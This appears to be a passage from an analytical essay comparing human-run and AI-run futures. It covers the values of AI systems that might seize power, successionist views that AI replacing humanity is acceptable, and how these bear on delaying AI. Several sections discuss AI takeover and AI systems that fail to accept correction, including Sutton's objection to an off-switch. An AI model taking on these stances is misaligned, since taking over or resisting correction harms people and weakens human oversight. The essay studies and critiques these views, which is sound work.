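He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that people can still benefit from both. Developers reward models for seeming helpful and kind, and they can watch a model far more closely than society watches a person. He thinks the models of early 2025 already lived up to human moral standards better than people do.

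But Davidson sees that he can't just compare an average AI with an average person, because the average person wouldn't seize power. As an invented example, suppose we score values from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). People average 50 and don't vary much, while AI systems average 70 but vary enormously. If only those below 30 would take over, most of the people in that group will score just under 30, but many of the AI systems could be close to 0. The higher AI average is then weak evidence about the values of the AI systems that would take over.

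Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether an agent seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on its willingness to cooperate and accept correction. Developers might fail to make an AI accept correction but still give it fairly good goals. Selection for seizing power also makes the human case worse, since the people most likely to do it include narcissists and psychopaths. A person may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which is probably not true of an AI with strange aims. But Davidson notes that a ruler who already has everything may have fewer reasons to mistreat others.

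He also gives a reason to doubt his own optimism. Developers may train future systems mostly on tasks such as programming, with automatic scoring and relatively little attention to kindness. A system trained this way might come to love well-organised code and steady progress, and to dislike anything the task doesn't require. These are recognisably human aims, but a universe devoted to them could be almost empty of value. He still expects such systems to create a good deal of value, because their training would also include some kindness.

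The value claim could still be true even if Davidson is right. A future under a human dictator is only one kind of human-run future, and probably one of the worst. An AI takeover could be better than that and still much worse than a future in which many people share power. His comparison matters most to people who have to divide their efforts between preventing AI takeovers and preventing human ones. It also undermines the assumption that human control is enough to keep the future good.

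### How close people would come to the best future

If good futures are a small target, people might miss it too. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's Better Futures series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that people are likely to miss it unless they deliberately aim at it.

They measure other futures against one that goes exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of what might happen. A "eutopia" has at least 90 percent of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. They define these amounts using gambles. For example, a eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if an even chance of eutopia or extinction soon would be better than having that other future for certain.

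Then they describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal or digital being suffers. It sounds like a eutopia, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could easily lack most of the value that was possible:

- It may be far too small. If more good lives make the world better, a galaxy of flourishing people could be worth billions of times as much as one solar system.
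- Its people may misunderstand wellbeing. They might create blissful minds with no friends or knowledge when those things matter too, or devote vast resources to friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters.
- They may treat digital beings as property. Even if the beings don't suffer, they could be much worse off than they might have been.
- They may let whoever gets to distant stars first keep them, and so leave most of the universe to a few people who waste it.

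Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. With ten factors at 0.8 each, the total is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Such a future does well on every factor and still gets only 11 percent of the possible value. A single factor close to zero would ruin it, just as a missing sense of boredom ruins the future in Yudkowsky's example. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as ones full of suffering. It also warns that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth almost nothing compared with the best.

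"Almost nothing" can be misleading here, because a world with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value isn't necessarily bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that it could be far better than today's world, with real joy and freedom. Proponents of the standard argument often mean something harsher, a universe in which nobody enjoys anything. The two kinds of future can score almost the same on a scale that runs up to the best possible one.

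This essay supports the proponents' premise that only a narrow range of futures is good, but weakens their hope that people would reach one. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, people would reach 5, and a misaligned AI would reach 1. A takeover would then destroy 80 percent of the value people would have achieved, but that is only 4 points out of 100. Helping people to reach 10 instead of 5 would gain 5 points, which is more than would be gained by preventing a takeover that was otherwise certain.

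People may do much better than 5. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that people will probably miss a target because it is small. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. Not everyone would have to try, either. A minority could bargain with everyone else, as Greenblatt expects, and the rest could pursue whatever they liked. This would work only if the minority were right about what is valuable and had something to bargain with.

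## Whether preferring a human future is a prejudice

Some people who work on AI think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity, a view Andrew Critch named successionism. Several successionists regard the wish to keep humans in charge as a prejudice, much like racism. That is a serious objection to preferring a human future only because humans are human. But people have other reasons. The most obvious is that an AI takeover could kill billions of people who want to live, and someone can object to that without prejudice.

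### The argument between Page and Musk

The best-known accusation of this kind comes from a private conversation between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk described it in April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and now accuses of betraying its nonprofit mission. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015 and said OpenAI exists because of that insult.

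This is Musk's account, given about eleven years later in a trial where it helped him show that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark, who knew both men, remembers something similar but milder. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he recalls Page arguing at Musk's birthday party that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Someone could believe that without thinking it would be fine for AI to kill everyone.

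Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word in the 1970s to criticise how people treat animals. He argued that equal pain matters equally, whoever feels it, but not that all lives are equally valuable or that anyone must let a cleverer being replace them. By this definition, it is speciesist to ignore a conscious AI's suffering because the AI isn't human, but not to object to being killed by an AI, as long as the person would also object to killing a conscious AI without good reason.

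### Any AI, a worthy AI or an inevitable one

Successionists make at least three different claims. Some suggest that any sufficiently capable AI would be a fitting heir to humanity. Others would accept only an AI that met a high standard. A third group argues mainly that succession will happen whatever people want.

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, comes closest to accepting any capable AI. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he thinks people should have faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems and develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even if that harms humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes Verdon's reasoning. Verdon argues that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy, so the universe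 favours futures in which matter captures more of it, and people should help this process along.

Even if Verdon is right about the physics, it doesn't follow that these futures are good. A machine that turned galaxies into paperclips would also capture a great deal of energy. Other measures borrowed from science have the same problem. One critic of successionism points out that random noise is the most complex thing possible under a standard mathematical definition of complexity, and that entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas.

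Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that they would want it to replace them. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, could name only the keynote speakers, but she reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Faggella suggested that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness. Humanity carries it for now, he said, but AI might carry it much further and experience kinds of bliss that people can't imagine.

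This gives people a reason to hand over the future only if the AI is conscious and its experiences are good. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses similar conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). One is consciousness, which in humans seems closely linked to brain waves. Existing AI systems have nothing like brain waves. He would also be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals, but he isn't sure whether many copies of one model working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He would want them to have art, philosophy and curiosity too. Any AI with a goal will do some science, since even a paperclip maximiser needs physics, but it may have no reason to make music.

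A misaligned AI could meet these conditions only by luck, because nobody would have checked it before it took over. So anyone who wants a worthy successor has strong reasons to prevent a misaligned takeover. But some of Faggella's guests had much lower standards. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Today's language models would already meet that standard, even if they feel nothing.

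The claim that succession is inevitable comes mainly from Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he gave four steps:

1. Nobody governs all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
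4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that either AI systems or humans augmented with AI will succeed today's humans. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but they are less secure than Sutton suggests. Countries have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous technologies without a common government. Intelligence also doesn't always bring power. The cleverest people rarely rule, and Sutton himself said in the interview that most of humanity has little influence over who controls states or atom bombs. The gap between a superintelligence and people would be far larger than the gaps among people, so the last step, that the most intelligent will gain power, may still be true. But it needs the same support as any other forecast of AI takeover.

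His conclusion is also broader than it sounds. If augmented humans can count as successors, succession might happen without AI replacing anyone.

Something can also be inevitable and bad. Musk shares much of Sutton's forecast but dislikes what it predicts. He expects humans to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence exists, according to an Axios report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*. Sutton told Patel that the outcomes could be good or bad, but in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he asks people to embrace the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

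Sutton's moral argument is about freedom. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a 2023 conference in Toronto, Sutton said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He would sometimes treat them more like citizens, but not systems such as self-driving cars. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who spoke alongside him, said history has virtually no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to accept, since humans have driven many animal species to extinction, usually without meaning to.

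Sutton also compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents wouldn't, but they control small children closely, and societies lock up adults who attack others. Treating AI systems like people would therefore still allow a lot of control over them, especially while nobody knew what they would do.

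### Letting aligned AI govern

In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander objects that critics sometimes call people successionists merely because they would let AI systems govern. He reserves "true successionism" for the view that AI should take over and kill humans or trample on their interests, which he considers very bad. He contrasts it with "handoverism", the view that aligned AI systems in control might serve human interests well.

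In the weakest version Alexander imagines, military robots support democracy for its own sake, as many human soldiers do now. He thinks robots that simply obeyed a president would let the president seize power at any time. In a stronger version, people elect an AI president that is honest, humble and better than every human candidate. He argues that government exists to help people achieve their goals, so automating it is not degrading.

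Such a handover would still be a human-run future in the sense used here, as long as the AI systems kept serving human aims. So someone can want AI presidents and still prefer a human future. The danger is that people might misjudge the systems and be unable to take back control. Mowshowitz opposes handing over control but thinks the proposed alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows that avoids both problems is not to build superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects government by AI for a different reason. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei compares it to autocracy and says people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. This objection would apply even to a wise and kind AI, so it doesn't depend on thinking less of artificial minds.

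### Whether AI systems are humanity's descendants

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson argues that future AI systems are our descendants, so it makes more sense to indulge them than to fear them as rivals. He says that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones.

Hanson means this literally. He explains that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant of something is a later thing that resembles it and that it helped to cause. DNA is only one way of passing on similarities. For hundreds of thousands of years, humans have changed mainly through culture, and a person who influences a stranger's behaviour has a cultural descendant. By this definition, a novel is a descendant of its author. AI systems inherit nearly all the human culture they can, so Hanson regards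 them as especially worthy descendants.

One reader objected that even if AIs can be called our descendants, people have no reason to feel about them as they feel about their grandchildren. People care about their biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and calling something else a descendant doesn't transfer that concern. This seems right. Evolution may explain why parents indulge their children, but people don't love their children because a theory of selection classifies them as descendants.

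AI systems can also be both descendants and rivals. The first powerful ones will exist alongside billions of living people and use some of the same resources. Hanson's list of the descendants most worth indulging includes "those who least hurt other descendants", and an AI that killed every human child would do very badly by that standard.

Sutton is less definite about kinship. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that the Nazis were human, and that people would still worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis. If Patel is right, kinship is a poor guide to how safe or good a successor would be, whether it is human or an AI we call our child.

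### Taking humanity's side

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He thought critics of speciesism were asking why humans matter more from the point of view of the universe, a question that nobody could answer or needed to. Williams replied that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. People can therefore give special weight to humans without claiming that humans have a cosmic rank. In his view, human ethics has to start from the fact that humans are important to humans.

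Samuel gives a similar reply to successionists, who say people should accept being replaced by a more valuable species. She asks who that species would be more valuable to.

Williams tested his view with a story about wise, fair and benevolent aliens who know a great deal about us. After careful thought, they conclude that the universe would be better without humans. Some humans might study the aliens' reasons, find them convincing and offer to help. Williams thought the only question left to ask these people would be whose side they were on.

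Singer objected that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. A white supremacist can say that he is merely on the side of his own people. Williams thought the cases differed, partly because racists rarely appeal to race alone. They usually add false claims about other races, whereas people often help someone simply because that person is human. But the fact that people reason this way doesn't show that they should.

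The loyalty Williams defends is easier to justify if it has limits. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but they may not kill the stranger's child to get their own a better school place. If loyalty to humanity works like this, people may refuse to be replaced but may not torture conscious AI systems for convenience. The accusation of speciesism is then much weaker, because people can be loyal in this way while accepting that an AI's pain counts as much as theirs.

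Refusing to build a successor is also different from oppressing one, because an AI civilisation that nobody creates has no members who could complain. A total utilitarian would still count its absence as a loss, though not a loss to anybody. Once conscious AI systems exist, they will have claims of their own, and loyalty to humans will be harder to defend when it conflicts with those claims.

One critic of successionism defends something close to Williams's view as a kind of territoriality, in which people may have goals, protect themselves and keep their part of the universe without proving that this is best for everyone. A reader replied that the owners of AI companies could use the same defence to justify building whatever they liked, and that an AI that wanted all the galaxies could use it too. This objection works against a right to pursue any goal, but much less well against a right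 to keep what one already has, since a company that builds a dangerous AI puts everyone else's lives at risk.

### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Some philosophers argue that there are reasons beyond loyalty to care about humanity's survival. Johann Frick, in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He mentions features that could explain this value, including the human capacities for language and rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make and enjoy art.

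Frick thinks the right response to something with final value is usually to preserve it, not to make as much of it as possible. A person who loves a great painting wants it to survive, but doesn't have to want a million more like it. So Frick can say that human extinction would be a terrible loss without accepting that people ought to fill the galaxies with happy beings.

A successionist could point out that an AI might have all the features on Frick's list, and would then seem to have final value too. But a second valuable thing doesn't make up for the destruction of the first. Few people, for example, would destroy the *Mona Lisa* to replace it with a slightly better portrait. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better.

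The critic who wrote about territoriality imagines somebody offering to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that are greener and have more birdsong, and calling anyone who prefers the real trees backward. One reader thought this example made the successionist's case too hard to defend, since nobody would call plastic an improvement. The reader imagined a better forest, with redwood-sized trees that bear peaches, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no mosquitoes. The reader would be delighted if it existed and would give up many ordinary forests for it, but not all of them, because variety is valuable too.

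Most people could probably agree with that about AI civilisations. They might welcome a flourishing one in a distant galaxy and still want humanity to go on. The speciesism charge applies to Frick's view only if humanity's final value comes from belonging to *Homo sapiens* and not from what people can do. The view is also limited because, if people have reason to preserve humanity but not to multiply it, a small human population on one planet might be enough, and AI systems could have everything else.

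In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks what people's own lives would be like if humanity had no future. He asks readers to imagine living to a normal age but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also considers a world in which nobody can have children any more, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. In both cases, Scheffler expects people to lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, may see little point in looking for a treatment that will arrive after the last patient has died. He concludes that in some ways it matters more to us that strangers will live after us than that we survive.

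AI successors might prevent part of this loss. A mathematician might be content to leave a half-finished proof to AI systems that outlasted humanity. But the cancer researcher would have no patients to help, and a parent hoping for grandchildren would get no comfort from knowing that AI systems would survive. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people reason to care what their successors are like and how much of human life they would continue. This concern isn't speciesist, because an artificial being that took up people's projects and loved what they loved would satisfy much of it.

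### Killing and consent

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a narrower conclusion in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017). She starts from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons why causing or allowing human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many future people from existing, it would end intelligent life and civilisation, it could bring people painful or early deaths, and it could leave the last generation in despair.

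Finneron-Burns accepts only death and despair as reasons why human extinction would be wrong. On her theory, people who never exist can't reject anything, so extinction doesn't wrong them. She allows that the loss of civilisation might be sad, but holds that only harm to particular people can make an act wrong. If everybody freely chose to have no more children and nobody suffered as a result, she would see nothing wrong with the extinction that followed.

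By this standard, a misaligned takeover that killed people would be about as wrong as anything could be. This objection isn't speciesist, because it would apply equally if humans were planning to wipe out a peaceful civilisation of conscious machines. The happiness of the AI systems that came afterwards wouldn't excuse the killing.

Consent is also the issue on which successionists differ most. Sutton told Patel it was "a very important point" that change should be voluntary. By Musk's account, Page didn't care about consent at all. A biologist at Faggella's event wanted humans to merge with AI, and said only a select group would make it through the change. He would need to explain what happens to the rest and whether anyone would ask for their consent.

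It is hard to say what voluntary replacement would require. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously, and a majority can't consent to somebody else's death. The simplest answer is to let each person decide while everyone else lives on as before. Humanity would then disappear only if every generation made the same choice. Even individual consent would be hard to interpret, because an AI capable of replacing people may also be able to persuade them to accept it. Kulveit notes that some people already give money and emotional loyalty to chatbots and campaign for their rights, and he expects future systems to be much better at winning people over.

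The next table covers these reasons and one more, that an AI-run future might have little value. For each reason, it shows how far the charge of speciesism applies and a kind of replacement that someone with only that reason could accept.

| Reason for preferring a human future | Does the charge of speciesism apply? | Replacement this reason would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans matter | Yes | None |
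| Loyalty to humanity | Partly, though loyal people can still give full weight to an AI's pain | Replacement by beings that people regard as their own |
| Humanity has final value | Only if the value comes from species membership | AI control of everywhere except a lasting human home |
| Human lives depend on a human future for their meaning | No, if beings of another kind could continue what people care about | Successors who take up human projects |
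| People would die or lose control without their consent | No | Voluntary extinction |
| The AI-run future would contain little of value | No, if the standard of value ignores species | Replacement by AI with good aims |

Someone who holds several of these views can reject a replacement on the basis of one, even if the others would allow it. But someone whose only objection is that a takeover would be murder has not yet given a reason to oppose a gentle and voluntary handover.

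### How bad people think extinction would be

Experiments suggest that most people think first about the deaths. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported several in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes, namely peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would end a civilisation that could have lasted for billions of years.

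The participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. They counted people who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In one experiment, they randomly assigned different versions of the story to about 1,250 members of the British public.

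| Version of the story | Roughly how many found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| It kills zebras | 44% |
| It makes people infertile but harms nobody otherwise | 47% |
| It kills people, and participants hear about the long-term consequences | 50% |
| It kills people, and humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future | 77% |

Without prompting, only about a quarter shared Parfit's view. The share roughly doubled when the scenario involved no deaths, which suggests that the deaths had kept people from thinking about the loss of the future. The zebra results also suggest this. People seem to worry about humans as individuals but about zebras as a species, so they notice the end of a species more readily when it isn't their own. This fits poorly with the idea that people want to avoid extinction mainly out of attachment to *Homo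 sapiens*.

The last version shows that many people do care about the long-run future if they expect it to be wonderful, but it doesn't show whether that future has to be human. No version mentioned successors, so participants probably assumed that nothing would follow extinction. A better test of the value claim would add an outcome in which everyone dies and conscious AI systems flourish, and another in which people become infertile and the same AI systems replace them peacefully. If people objected much less to the second, their main concern would be the killing, but if they objected almost as much, they would probably value humanity itself. Samuel is surely right that most people would find Faggella's ideas repugnant, but either concern could explain why.

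### Why successionism spreads

Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why people come to accept it, whether or not it is true. He thinks AI developers are under psychological strain. Many know the arguments that their work could lead to disaster, but want to think of themselves as good people. Even if the work goes well, it may make human skill and achievement obsolete, which is sad to think about. Kulveit predicts that ideas that relieve this strain will spread. Successionism relieves it very well, because if AI is humanity's rightful heir, the people building it are heroes.

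He argues that successionists can build their case largely by combining ideas that people already find attractive, such as ideas about human cruelty, our treatment of other animals, progress, and AI systems as our children. The charge of speciesism gets its moral force from the struggle against racism, in which people were right to extend their concern to those they had excluded. He adds that language models may also spread such ideas, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win people's sympathy.

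One commenter thought it was bad form to explain why opponents hold a view before answering their arguments. The commenter added that one could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI risk, because they too get to be heroes and belong to a community that rewards alarm. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas about AI doom, and he accepted that he should have used several examples.

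The commenter is right that this kind of explanation can't show who is mistaken, since people can believe something true because it comforts them. But it gives AI developers a reason to be suspicious of their own judgement, because deciding that human extinction would be acceptable removes the strongest moral objection to their work.

In an appendix, Kulveit argues against the view itself. He thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the kind likely to happen if nobody prevents it. He also thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together. If a much wiser humanity decided after long reflection to hand over to AI, he would regard that as very different from losing control through competition between companies. He writes that most humans want their children to inherit the future,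 so anyone who wanted AI to replace humanity soon would have to use force or trickery.

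## What the distinction changes about slowing AI down

People who want to delay advanced AI usually argue that waiting would make a catastrophe less likely. The length of delay this could justify depends on which catastrophe they mean. If a takeover would destroy nearly all future value, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify decades of delay. If the main harm is that people alive today would die, supporters of delay have to weigh those deaths against the ones that AI might have prevented in the meantime.

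### Barnett's objection to the usual case for delay

In a 2025 post, Barnett reconstructs the case for delay that he hears most often from effective altruists. The first step is Bostrom's astronomical waste argument for putting safety ahead of speed. The second is that AI is an existential risk, because it could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that slowing it down would give people time to make it safer. On this argument, some people alive today would die before AI could cure their diseases, but this loss looks negligible beside everything that could happen over the next billion years.

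As in his earlier posts, Barnett objects that the first step fits an asteroid strike better than an AI takeover, because a takeover could leave a civilisation behind. He thinks people join the steps by assuming that the human species matters as a category. He finds this strange, because it is concern neither for all sentient beings nor for particular people who exist. In the comments he compares it to a nationalist caring more about the nation's survival than about the people living in it.

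He accepts that a utilitarian could consistently defend delay, for example by arguing that the AI systems wouldn't be conscious or would cause immense suffering. But he complains that effective altruists rarely give such arguments or evidence for them.

Barnett is right that the case he describes is missing a premise, but it needn't be a preference for the human species. Many people who leave out the value claim are probably imagining a future full of paperclips, and someone who expects that can want a delay without caring what species anyone belongs to. Yudkowsky had defended the value claim in 2009, and Greenblatt had defended it on broadly utilitarian grounds in a reply to Barnett. Neither argument is speciesist, though either may fail.

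One commenter argued that people can only judge a future by their own values, and that they share far more of these with the next generation than with AI systems, because generations share genes and culture. Barnett suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. The commenter also argued that, however good an AI's values would be, people alive today have no right to trade away the influence of later generations, because they have inherited obligations from earlier generations and owe something to later ones. This second argument isn't utilitarian, which fits Barnett's thesis, but it is based on inheritance and obligation rather than a preference for human genes.

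Another commenter wanted to base the case for caution on the common-sense view that human extinction would be terrible. Barnett doubted that most people care about extinction as much as they care about themselves and their families. In one scenario he imagined, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to prefer the first. They probably would, but the first is so much better for everyone alive that people could prefer it and still care a good deal about the species. A fairer test would give living people the same lives in both scenarios.

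### Risk levels and risk reductions

Barnett thinks that if only people alive now matter, many of them should want AI sooner, because it could cure diseases and perhaps ageing. He favours speed for people who put the chance of extinction from AI below about 15 percent, and accepts that delay makes sense for those who put it above about 50 percent. Between those figures, he thinks the case for speed is still strong unless someone is unusually risk-averse.

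These levels are a poor guide to whether to wait, because the benefit of a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 12 percent and a ten-year delay would cut it to 1 percent. Waiting might then be better for people alive today, even though Barnett's rule favours speed. If the risk is 60 percent and no amount of work would reduce it, a delay would only postpone that risk.

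Barnett makes a more useful calculation in the comments. He supposes that a ten-year pause would cut everyone's risk of dying from AI from 2 percent to 1 percent. About 68 million people die each year, so 680 million, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, would die during the pause. The commenter he was answering agreed that a pause would leave living people worse off if it lowered the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected it to lower the risk by notably more.

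### Bostrom's surgery patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

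(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold is much lower if the medicine adds fewer years of life. If it extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom notes that x is the probability of extinction, not of misalignment. Since a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, he thinks even a 100 percent chance of building one could plausibly be tolerable under these assumptions. For example, if a takeover killed half of humanity and the survivors lived for 1,400 years, people would live 700 years on average, far more than the usual 40. But if the survivors got no new medicine and still lived 40 years, the average would be 20, and people would be better off never building it.

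In practice people can also wait and launch later. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Living people should then wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch after eight months, when it reaches about 19 percent.

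The death rate he uses is too high for short delays. Forty years of remaining life implies 2.5 percent a year only if people are equally likely to die at every age, but most people die old. About 0.75 percent of living people die each year. The same formula with that figure implies that people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent, which takes 11 years. The wait should be a little shorter than that because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still around a decade rather than eight months.

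In Bostrom's basic model, caring less about distant years favours a later launch, as does being more cautious about gambling with one's life. Expecting a much better life after the launch favours an earlier one. He also suggests that safety work will progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore often recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

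Many readers disliked the moral assumptions of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the discussion, Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a better view. Another reader complained that the paper often states its conclusions without this qualification. The working paper calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the forum copy calls this only "plausible".

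One commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. This lengthened the best delay in the example above from eight months to 11 years, even with Bostrom's high death rate. His case for speed therefore depends on living people caring almost nothing about future generations.

### When the benefit is wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, the planner's decision depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off, and the planner accepts much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

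Suppose, for example, that a year of life is now worth 80 to the average person, and no amount of money could raise it above 100. A planner who could use AI to make everyone unimaginably rich should accept an extinction risk of at most 20 percent, since (1 − 0.2) × 100 = 80. If AI would also double how long people live, the limit rises to 60 percent. If there were no ceiling on how much wealth could improve a year of life, a large enough gain could justify almost any risk.

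Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result than Bostrom. With what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, their planner would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely, and might refuse to build transformative AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. They say, crediting Jones, that only unlimited gains in wellbeing would overturn this result. Their planner cares about human welfare, so a flourishing AI civilisation would not make up for human extinction. Someone who accepts Barnett's view of AI successors could agree with their economics and still think they had overestimated the loss from extinction.

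### A ten-year delay

Whether someone should support slowing AI down depends on which claims they accept. As a rough calculation, if 0.75 percent of living people die each year, a ten-year delay means about 7.5 percent of them die before AI can help. Someone who cares only about living people, and counts each death equally, should support the delay if it lowers the average person's chance of dying from AI by more than about 7.5 percentage points.

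If takeover kills everyone, a ten-year delay has to lower the chance of takeover by 7.5 percentage points to be justified on these grounds. If takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, each point of reduction prevents half as many expected deaths, so the delay has to lower the chance by 15 points. A person who accepts that guess and puts the chance of takeover at 10 percent can't justify a ten-year delay on these grounds, even if it would remove the risk entirely. A one-year delay would need to lower the chance by only 1.5 points.

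The 15-point figure is based on the assumption that people who survive a takeover get the same benefits they would from aligned AI. If survivors get none, a takeover deprives everyone of the benefits, whether or not it kills them. For someone who mainly cares about those benefits, a fall of about 7.5 points would again be enough.

The result is very different if future generations count and an AI-run future would be nearly worthless. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a total utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to prevent one percentage point of existential risk. A ten-year delay would then be justified if it lowered the chance of takeover by only about a millionth of a percentage point.

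That figure ignores other dangers during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from launching AI against the background risks that build up while people wait, and finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a war or pandemic ends civilisation during the ten years, and that aligned AI would have prevented it. The value of an AI-run future then matters a great deal, because the AI might leave something behind after a catastrophe, while the war or pandemic would leave nothing.

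| What someone cares about and expects | Fall in takeover risk needed to justify ten years' delay |
|---|---|
| Living people only, and takeover kills everyone | 7.5 points |
| Living people only, and takeover kills half | 15 points |
| All future value, an AI-run future is worthless, and there are no other dangers | About a millionth of a point |
| All future value, an AI-run future is worthless, and there is a 1% chance of another catastrophe | About 1 point |
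| The same, but an AI-run future is worth 90% of a human-run one | About 10 points |

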